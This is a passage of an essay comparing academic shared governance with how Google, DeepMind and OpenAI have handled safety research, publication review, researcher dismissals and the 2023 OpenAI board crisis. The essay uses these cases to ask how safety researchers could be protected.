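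The department thought the senate should not interfere. Its members had found money that they could spend more freely than almost any grant, and they asked why other professors should have a say in their research. Such disputes are difficult for shared governance. Academic freedom protected the department's choice of sponsor as much as anyone's choice of subject, but the colleagues who objected also had a stake because the deal could affect the whole university's reputation. A safety team that welcomed extra computing power from a product division might resent scrutiny by other researchers for much the same reason.

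There was less direct interference than critics had feared. Three years into the deal, Kreeger reported in *The Scientist* that many students said Novartis had neither blocked nor slowed their work. They were angry that the university had not asked them before giving the company a right to review it. University officials later said the company had reviewed about 375 research abstracts.

The outside review, led by the sociologist Lawrence Busch of Michigan State University, appeared in 2004. It concluded that "there appears little rationale for repeating the approach", according to a press article reposted by GMWatch, a campaign group opposed to genetically modified crops. The reviewers also examined the case of Ignacio Chapela, an outspoken critic of the deal whom the university had denied tenure in late 2003. They took no position on whether he deserved tenure, but had "little doubt" that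 the relationship with Novartis had been a factor, and pointed to a potential conflict of interest among administrators. The university gave him tenure in 2005.

The contract's careful division of seats did little to address the most serious problem the reviewers identified, which arose in a personnel decision outside both committees.

### Nancy Olivieri at Toronto

The dispute over Nancy Olivieri's research tested the freedom to publish more directly. Olivieri, a blood specialist at the University of Toronto and its affiliated Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need regular transfusions. The drug company Apotex sponsored the trials. In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients and wanted to tell them. Apotex disputed her interpretation, ended the trials and threatened legal action if she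 disclosed the risk. She had signed a contract that gave the company control over disclosure for a period after the trial. She informed the patients anyway and published the findings in 1998.

During these years the university was negotiating a multimillion-dollar donation from Apotex, and the university's president lobbied the Canadian government on drug patent rules that mattered to the company. In January 1999 the hospital removed Olivieri as head of its programme for inherited blood disorders. The faculty association and scientists abroad protested, and a settlement later that month restored much of Olivieri's position.

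Jon Thompson, Patricia Baird and Jocelyn Downie investigated the affair for the Canadian Association of University Teachers. Their 2001 report largely vindicated Olivieri and found that neither the university nor the hospital had effectively supported her against the company. An earlier review commissioned by the hospital was more critical of her conduct. The scientific disagreement outlasted the dispute, and regulators in Europe and later the United States approved deferiprone for some patients. The legal threat mattered whether or not Olivieri was right about the drug, because patients had an interest in hearing about a possible risk while experts still disagreed.

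Olivieri kept a university post and managed to publish, but she suffered greatly for it. Her contract and the hospital were the weak points in her protection. A professor can sign away the freedom to publish before having any results, and a university's rules give limited protection to someone whose clinic belongs to another institution. A company's safety researchers usually start with less protection on both counts, because they sign confidentiality terms when they join and their employer owns the laboratory.

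### How Texas took the power back

The faculty at both Berkeley and Toronto kept their formal powers after the dispute. The Texas Legislature removed many such powers from faculty at the state's public universities with *S.B. No. 37* (2025), which abolished every faculty senate there on September 1, 2025, unless the governing board had created or ratified it under the new rules.

| Decision | AAUP model | Texas law |
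|---|---|---|
| Creating a senate | Faculty, administration and board act jointly | Only the governing board can create one |
| Choosing its members | The faculty chooses them by its own procedures | By default, the president appoints one member from each college and the faculty elects the others |
| Academic policy | The faculty has primary responsibility, and the board rarely overrules it | The senate can only advise |
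| Appointments | The faculty acts first, and the board normally agrees | Professors without an administrative post can't have the final say |
| Discipline and dismissal | A faculty committee hears the case | Only the president, the provost or someone they designate can take part in the decision |

Unless the board decides otherwise, a senate can have at most 60 members, with at least two from each college. In a college with only two seats, the president fills one. The president also picks the senate's presiding officer and can remove members on the provost's recommendation. The president's appointees can serve six years in a row, while elected members have to leave for two years after each two-year term, so the most experienced members will tend to be appointees.

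The legislators kept the phrase "shared governance" but redefined it as a system in which the board has ultimate authority and allows "appropriate consultation" with professors and others. An AI company could easily adopt the same vocabulary.

Texas kept tenure in this law, but tenure loses much of its value if an administrator decides whether there is cause to dismiss someone. A president could presumably designate a committee of professors to judge the case, but the law does not require this.

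The Paisano, a student newspaper in San Antonio, reported that the University of Texas System's regents let campus presidents dissolve their faculty senates and replace them with less independent bodies. KERA News' *Professors, students push back as Texas A&M regents increase curriculum oversight* (2026) reports that Texas A&M's senate was dissolved and that, under a new policy, professors can lose their jobs for straying from an approved syllabus on race or gender. Administrators there asked the philosophy professor Martin Peterson to remove some of the Plato from a course. According to KSAT's *Universities to detail progress on new Texas law that increased state scrutiny* (2026), public university systems have reviewed thousands of courses. The law's author, Brandon Creighton, now runs the Texas Tech system and has barred teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity in most of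 its lower-level courses. Faculty groups are suing.

The senate rules don't explain all of this. Universities were also reacting to a secretly recorded video of a class on gender identity and to pressure from the governor and the president of the United States. But the law now leaves professors with only the right to give advice in response to that pressure.

In May 2026 the University of Texas System's regents gave campus presidents more control and barred professors from appealing when a president eliminates a whole programme and the jobs tied to it, according to Texas Public Radio's *Mock funeral mourns death of academic freedom* (2026). Professors had previously had a formal role in reviewing academic programmes, and some jobs, before the university cut them. Closing a programme lets a university dismiss professors who are protected from removal without accusing them of anything. A company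 could do the same to a safety team by calling the closure a reorganisation.

Robert Albritton, who chairs Texas A&M's board of regents, makes a serious argument that a state university has to listen to the people whom Texans elect. Students and taxpayers have interests that professors may neglect, and some of the programmes at issue are small. The women's, gender and sexuality studies department at the University of Texas at Austin had 13 faculty members and 24 undergraduates majoring in the subject. But an elected government's right to decide how to spend public money doesn't settle whether it should also decide which ideas a course may contain. Investors in an AI company can also say that the money is theirs, but their claim is weaker than voters' because they represent only themselves.

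### What a company could copy

Most of the faculty dismissal procedure would work in a company. An employment contract can set a probation period, require written charges, provide a hearing before elected colleagues and guarantee a year's pay. A company could also promise that executives will give written reasons whenever they overrule researchers on research questions. None of this requires the company to give up profit or let researchers decide what it sells. The Texas case suggests that such rules should be placed where a single change of leadership can't undo them, and that they should cover closing a team as well as dismissing a person.

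Other parts of the university model depend on conditions outside the employment contract. A university president doesn't own shares that fall when a professor publishes bad news, and nobody can buy the university to change its policy. American professors who hold this much power have also lost labour rights because the Supreme Court's 1980 Yeshiva ruling treated such professors at a private university as managers. A professor who loses a fight at one university can look for a post at hundreds of others with similar rules, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models.

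Having no shareholders protects universities only partly, because they can still depend on donors and sponsors, as Berkeley and Toronto did. They do have a reason to publish, since published research is a large part of what they exist to produce. Even so, the AAUP's 1940 statement makes an exception to full freedom of research for work done "for pecuniary return", which should rest on an understanding with the institution's authorities. In a company, that exception could cover nearly all research, so safety researchers would need an explicit contractual right to publish, with a short list of the secrets that the company may remove.

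## Google: DeepMind's bid for independence and the review of ethics papers

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years asking Google for structural protection. As part of the sale, Google had promised DeepMind's founders that it would set up an ethics board to oversee the technology, and had reportedly agreed that DeepMind's work would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. Google did not disclose who sat on the board.

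### DeepMind's search for a separate structure

In 2017 the founders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that DeepMind would separate from Google and become a "global interest company", a term with no settled legal meaning. DeepMind's leaders proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

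Alphabet, Google's parent company, called off the talks in April 2021. It gave no detailed public explanation, but it had an obvious financial reason to refuse. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. Nearly all of DeepMind's income came from Alphabet, which would have had to keep funding research it no longer controlled. The founders had also sold the company willingly, and by 2017 they had little to bargain with except the threat to leave. They would have had much more leverage to demand a binding charter before the sale.

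Singh reports that, instead of a separate structure, DeepMind would have its work reviewed by an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Google said that progress was faster than ever and that a single unit would help it build more capable systems more safely. DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave staff much the same reasons in *Announcing Google DeepMind*. Hassabis now ran a larger organisation, but it was responsible for the models behind Google's products. Under Aghion and colleagues' model, this responsibility gave Google more reason to direct the lab's research.

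Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan, for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), that the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disagreed, saying DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. That may prove true, but the autonomy depends on Pichai's continued support.

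### The outside council of 2019

While DeepMind was still negotiating, Google tried an outside advisory body. Walker (2019) announced its eight members on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and the former diplomat William Burns. The council would discuss difficult subjects such as facial recognition at four meetings that year, and Google planned to publish a summary. The council had no power to stop a project, and Google did not commit to following its advice or to explaining why it rejected any.

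Google ended the council nine days later, before it had met. Employees had petitioned Google to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over the foundation's positions on transgender people and immigration. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company that had worked with the US military. Acquisti had already withdrawn. Google said in a note now at the top of Walker's announcement that the council could not work as the company wanted "in the current environment".

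Because the council never met, nobody knows whether Google would have listened to it. Its members had no fixed powers or protected terms, so Google could close it as easily as it had created it. The staff who objected greatly influenced whether the council survived, but they had no say in what replaced it. Letting researchers elect some members might have given the council more support, although the same argument over James could easily have arisen during an election.

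### The paper on large language models

Google's best-known dispute over a paper took place in Google Research, which was then separate from DeepMind. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led its Ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They argued that ever-larger language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training text, and could mislead people by producing fluent text without understanding it. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because such models help search engines understand and respond to users (Fortune, 2020).

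Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave two reasons. According to AI News (2021), he told staff that Gebru had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks for review, and that it had been submitted before the reviewers responded. In an email quoted by Fortune (2020), he also wrote that reviewers from several parts of the company thought the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work that had partly reduced the problems it described.

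The objection about quality was partly justified. To illustrate energy use, the paper cited an estimate that one way of designing and training a model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. David Patterson, Dean and colleagues later calculated, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), that this estimate was about 88 times too high. Google's engineers were well placed to notice such an error. Still, the authors could have corrected the figure or added a caveat without withdrawing the paper.

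Google also may not have been applying its usual standard. According to Information Age, Gebru's supporters at Google said the company had initially approved the paper internally. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said publicly that the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021 with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

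Gebru's complaint was largely about who could make the decision. In an internal email quoted by Data Center Dynamics, she wrote that any privileged person could block a paper "with zero conversation". Executives could have had legitimate concerns about the paper and still have followed a poor procedure. They did not publish the reviewers' comments at the time, so outsiders could not weigh the scientific objections against the commercial interest.

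### Whether Gebru resigned

Gebru told her managers that she would not retract the paper without further discussion. She set conditions for staying, which according to Dean included learning who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. If Google refused, she would leave after an appropriate time. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, criticising the company's record on diversity and suggesting that staff look for ways to apply pressure from outside.

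Google told Gebru on 2 December 2020 that it could not meet her conditions and accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Dean told staff that she had offered to resign, but Gebru said she hadn't resigned and had expected to continue the discussion after her holiday. In a message quoted by Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, Megan Kacholia, one of her managers, wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than she had proposed because parts of her email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

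Gebru did threaten to leave, so Google had some basis for saying she resigned. But the company chose the date and cited her conduct as the reason for it, which makes her departure look much more like a dismissal. Either way, a dispute over control of publication quickly became one over her employment. She had no hearing before other researchers, which a tenured professor facing dismissal would get at a university that follows the AAUP's rules.

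More than 1,200 Google employees signed a letter calling the episode "unprecedented research censorship", according to Gadgets 360. Pichai apologised for how her departure had affected staff and promised a review, but did not reinstate her.

### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics. Three employees said it had begun in June 2020, so it wasn't a response to her case. According to Insurance Journal's copy of the report, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as analysing faces or emotions and sorting people by race, gender or political views. VOA Learning English lists other topics, including bias in Google's own services, the oil industry,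 China, COVID-19 and self-driving vehicles.

The consultation was supposed to happen before the research, so it gave non-scientists influence over what was studied as well as what was published. Google already had a standard review to catch trade secrets and similar problems.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. One paper was about recommendation systems, such as the software that picks videos on YouTube. Dave and Dastin reported that a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. In the draft, the authors had warned of disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation, according to the passage Hasnain quotes in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*. In the published version, they wrote instead that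 such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

Reuters also described a paper about language models that could reveal personal data from their training text. After Google's review, the authors removed a discussion of how such disclosures might break copyright or European privacy law, and Google then published the paper.

Google had reasonable grounds for some of this scrutiny. It explained on an internal web page that even seemingly inoffensive projects can raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Computer scientists may get the law wrong, and a plaintiff could quote their mistake in court as the company's admission. Trade secrets are also a legitimate concern, and a reviewer can usually point to the exact sentence that reveals one.

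Changing a paper to protect the company's reputation is harder to justify, because almost any finding of harm can damage that reputation. Google's policy grouped reputational risks with legal and ethical ones, so researchers could not be sure which concern had led to an edit. A narrower rule could have let lawyers remove a doubtful legal claim without changing the experiment, its results or a plain description of the harm.

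### Mitchell's dismissal and Google's changes

Mitchell criticised Google's treatment of Gebru, and in January 2021 the company locked Mitchell out of its systems. Axios reported that she had used automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

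A company needs rules against copying confidential files, and those rules may have justified dismissing her whatever her motive. But Google investigated the breach and decided the penalty itself, at a time when she was among its most prominent internal critics. An outside hearing might have found the dismissal proper, but without one it's hard to know how much her criticism contributed.

Google announced changes to its personnel policies the same day. It promised to introduce new procedures for sensitive departures, add staff to work on retaining employees, and tie senior managers' performance reviews to diversity goals. It had just appointed Marian Croak, an engineering vice president, to lead its responsible AI research. At a staff meeting that week, research executives also promised a clearer publication process, including a questionnaire to identify papers that needed extra scrutiny.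 They said most papers would not need it.

The questionnaire probably helped researchers plan submissions, but none of the announced changes gave them a vote on disputed papers or an appeal to anyone outside management.

### DeepMind's publication limits

DeepMind also tightened its publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the lab had added vetting and bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

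Google had a strong commercial argument for the embargo. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the lab would not release such work for general use now. Delaying publication of an engineering method by six months can protect an investment and still let other scientists learn from it later.

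Researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the lab did not block papers on security flaws and routinely published them under a responsible disclosure policy, which gives developers time to fix a fault. DeepMind said its updated rules preserved researchers' ability to publish.

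A delay matters more for a safety finding than for most discoveries, because the model studied may be obsolete by the time the paper appears. A six-month delay could last for much of the time that customers use a particular version. Stricter review may also help explain the drop in DeepMind's publications that Strauss and colleagues noticed, but their data can't show how much.

DeepMind still publishes safety research. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists an April 2025 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Google also published a report on tests of its Gemini 3 model for severe risks and gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to the model. These examples rule out a general ban on safety publications, but they don't show what happens to the most awkward papers.

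The stricter rules may have made it harder to keep researchers. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the data firm Zeki showing that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki suggested that the publication rules had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. But staff also told Nolan about burnout, aggressive offers from rivals and the chance to get rich from shares in companies about to go public, so the rules may account for only a small part of the losses.

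### The weapons pledge

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons also depended on its executives. The company adopted the pledge in 2018, after about 4,000 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. In February 2025 it removed the pledge, along with a commitment not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* noted that Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the change. In it, he argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

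In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Staff also called for a standing ethics board, with employees on it, to review military deals, and some in London began a union drive.

Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes spending months asking senior people to help keep the lab to its commitment against autonomous weapons, and writes that nearly all declined. The dispute was about how Google used its models, not what Turner could study or publish. The pledge was company policy, so executives could reverse it without the consent of any staff body.

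### The safety councils in 2026

Google's documents from 2025 and early 2026 describe four bodies that review its AI models or advise on the risks.

| Body | Who sits on it or leads it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Members not named in Google's progress report | Approves releases of Google DeepMind's models |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations, and advises teams |
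| AGI Safety Council | Led by co-founder Shane Legg | Studies extreme risks and recommends safety measures |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Gives recommendations to the board and management |

Only the Launch Review forum has a stated power of approval. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council mainly as sources of evaluation and advice. Google DeepMind (2025) added in a December statement that the Responsibility and Safety Council monitors emerging risks and reviews safety assessments. None of these documents mentions elected members, protected terms or a researcher's right to appeal.

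Executives on a safety council can be useful. Legg knows the technology and can quickly warn the people in charge, and the directors on the AGI Futures Council connect it to Alphabet's board. An elected panel with no access to unreleased models might achieve less. But the named leaders are part of the management they advise, so these bodies offer little protection if top management wants to suppress a finding.

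### Reporting lines and contracts

Google can also reorganize a safety team without closing it. In January 2024 it restructured the Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that the team belonged to the global affairs division and had just lost its leader. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form. Three months later, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that Google Research's responsible AI teams would join DeepMind to be closer to where the company built its models.

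In August 2026 Google moved DeepMind's responsibility unit of about 90 people into global affairs, which also handles lobbying and public policy. The unit tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder for them to see what the Gemini teams were building, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused.

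Google said that bringing its responsibility teams together would help them influence safety across all its products. One argument for the move is that a unit outside DeepMind no longer answers to the people launching its models. But global affairs has its own interest in how findings look to legislators, and testers still need DeepMind's cooperation to see new models early. The effect on their work will depend heavily on whether Google guarantees them early access.

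Many DeepMind employees have also signed contracts that forbid them to disparage Google, even after they leave. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. Google said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. British law also prevents a contract from blocking legally protected whistleblowing, but a researcher who simply thinks a launch is unwise may not meet the conditions for that protection. Google has begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but had not removed it from existing ones by early November 2026, so it still covered many of the people who had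 worked there longest.

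## OpenAI in November 2023: when the staff sided with the chief executive

OpenAI already had much of the separation from investors that DeepMind failed to get from Google. A nonprofit board with no duty to investors controlled the company, and in November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, largely because almost the entire staff had threatened to leave. The episode counts against relying on employees to help shield safety work from executives, because the employees helped an executive defeat the directors who were supposed to hold him to the mission.

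### A board that investors could not remove

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. These could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it set up for-profit companies under the nonprofit and gave investors and employees equity in them. The investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that this cap was loose. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, so a cap at that level would have limited its profits only after they reached $1.3 trillion.

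The control rights were much stricter than the profit cap. The nonprofit's directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose and chose their own successors. Most of them held no equity. Investors could not vote them out, and normally only a fellow director or a state attorney general could sue them for neglecting the purpose. A majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive. TIME noted that Altman had helped design this arrangement.

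### Five days

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that Altman was dismissed because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, became interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

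The board spent the weekend negotiating over Altman's return, but on Sunday it appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati. The same day, Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reversed its decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed it too and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal. Some investors were exploring a lawsuit, but the other three directors still refused to give way.

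Altman and the board reached an agreement late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, and was joined by the economist Lawrence Summers and by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, who became chairman. Altman stayed off the board at first and accepted an investigation by an outside law firm. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

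### What the directors knew

Much of the evidence about the dismissal became public in spring 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, went to trial. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission.

Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he spent months gathering evidence. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) recounts that Sutskever's memo to the board described a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of setting executives against one another. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal and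 described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

One allegation concerned safety. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. She answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. If McCauley was right, the board could not rely on the information it needed to use its nearly complete legal power over the company.

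Altman disputed this account, testifying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict for OpenAI does not settle whether Altman was honest with his directors. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal.

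Personal rivalry may also have played a part. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) includes an email from that weekend in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, told colleagues that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss". The directors' main complaint was that they could not supervise Altman. This matters for safety but for everything else too, so the dismissal was not simply a contest between safety and profit.

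### How the letter came about

The trial exhibits also show that executives did much to organise the staff letter. Around midnight on Sunday, Altman texted Murati that "you all just need to get a petition of everyone saying they will quit", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*. He may not have started it, since he had asked her earlier that evening whether "team" should send the board a letter. At 1:16 a.m. Murati asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to confirm a line promising every employee a job there "with the same compensation". She told him she was taking the line out of the public document and would pass it on privately. Nadella confirmed the promise a few hours later.

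The published letter, reproduced by DailyAI, mentions the Microsoft jobs but not the pay. Outsiders therefore saw a threat from people who seemed ready to risk their income for Altman, while Murati planned to tell the staff privately that their pay was safe. According to the Sun Journal, the signers included Murati and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. Many employees would have known that people above them had signed.

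### Why the staff signed

Money is the most obvious motive for the staff to have sided with Altman. Employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. The sale was in its final stages and could have closed the following month, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. The shares had roughly tripled in value since an earlier sale, which valued the company at $29 billion.

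By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell shares told The Information that they expected either no sale or a lower price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that some outside investors considered valuing their stakes at zero. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was back on track as soon as Altman returned. It closed in February 2024.

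Invented numbers can illustrate the strength of this motive. Suppose an employee holds shares that would sell for $2 million in the planned sale, but thinks they will be worth $400,000 if Altman stays away. Altman's return is then worth $1.6 million to that employee. If the letter raises the chance of his return from 20% to 80%, the letter is worth 60% of that, or $960,000. But adding one name to a list of 700 might raise the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $1,600.

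So the shares give this employee a very strong reason to want the letter to succeed, but only a weak reason to sign it personally. Signing carries almost no risk, though, because Microsoft has promised a job at the same pay. Refusing means standing apart from nearly everyone at work, and perhaps from the next chief executive. A colleague with no shares would face the same low risk and the same social pressure to sign. Equity may well explain why most of the staff wanted Altman back, but social pressure is probably also needed to explain why 97% signed.

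There is some direct evidence of that pressure. The Irish Times reported that staff pushed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She isn't a neutral witness, because she lost her board seat in the dispute. But the fear would have been reasonable once Altman's return began to look likely.

Loyalty mattered too. The three researchers who resigned on Friday night left two days before Microsoft offered anyone a job and put their own shares at risk, so concern for the share price does not easily explain their decision.

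The board also gave the staff little reason to take its side. It accused Altman of a lack of candour but offered no examples. The company then had three chief executives in three days, counting Altman, as the board searched for his successor. In their letter, employees wrote that directors had told the leadership team that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". This is a defensible reading of the charity's duties, since a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity could in principle serve humanity by closing, but it was unlikely to persuade staff who had spent years building the company.

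Some of those who signed may have thought they were protecting the mission. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have done much the same work at an ordinary listed company, with no nonprofit board above them. Murati feared that researchers would scatter to Google DeepMind and to xAI, Musk's AI company. She testified that rallying them around Microsoft and Salesforce was a key part of her plan to hold OpenAI together, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He held a very large stake, which he put at about $7 billion in 2026, but he had voted to dismiss Altman despite holding it.

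### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a general theory of what went wrong. It starts from the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies abandon their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by dropping those commitments. Each small shareholder might prefer the company to keep them, but knows that one vote won't change the outcome, and so accepts the offer. Managers who want to keep their jobs drop the commitments before a bidder appears.

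The usual remedies take power away from shareholders, and OpenAI's structure did this thoroughly. The chapter argues that OpenAI then gave the shareholders' motive to employees and suppliers who hold large claims on future profit. It calls them "superstakeholders", and they have far more leverage than shareholders because of what they supply. A company carries on if an ordinary shareholder sells over a decision they dislike, but it has hardly anything left if all its researchers leave. Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

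Equity also makes employees more willing to accept risk. People who live on a salary usually want a stable employer, because they lose their jobs if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. An AI researcher with shares gains a lot from success and can find another job within days if the company collapses. The chapter therefore predicts that these employees will push for profit much as shareholders would. OpenAI could not easily have avoided giving employees equity, since a young company seldom has enough cash to match what rivals would pay scarce researchers.

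The staff seem to have had more leverage than the investors. The three remaining directors held out against investors' legal threats but gave way at the prospect of the staff leaving. McCauley had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure because it was meant to "resist pressure from investors", and in that narrow respect it worked.

The evidence on motive is weaker, and the chapter describes its own account of what happened as speculative. The natural test would be to compare employees who held a lot of equity with those who held little, but 97% of employees signed, so the two groups could hardly have differed. Even staff with no equity might have signed to save their jobs and projects.

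The chapter also discusses other ways to pay staff. A company could grant more shares when it meets safety goals and fewer after accidents, but then whoever measures safety would control everyone's pay, and shares that vest over three years won't reflect a danger that takes ten to appear. The company could instead pay cash raised from investors who accept lower returns in exchange for social benefit, but there are few such investors and AI companies need enormous sums.

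### What follows for staff bodies

McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest letting employees or AI safety organisations choose directors, instead of having a board pick its own successors. If OpenAI's whole staff had elected some of its directors in 2023, those directors would almost certainly have voted to bring Altman back. Employees who hold equity may vote for whatever they expect to help the share price, or for the person they associate with it.

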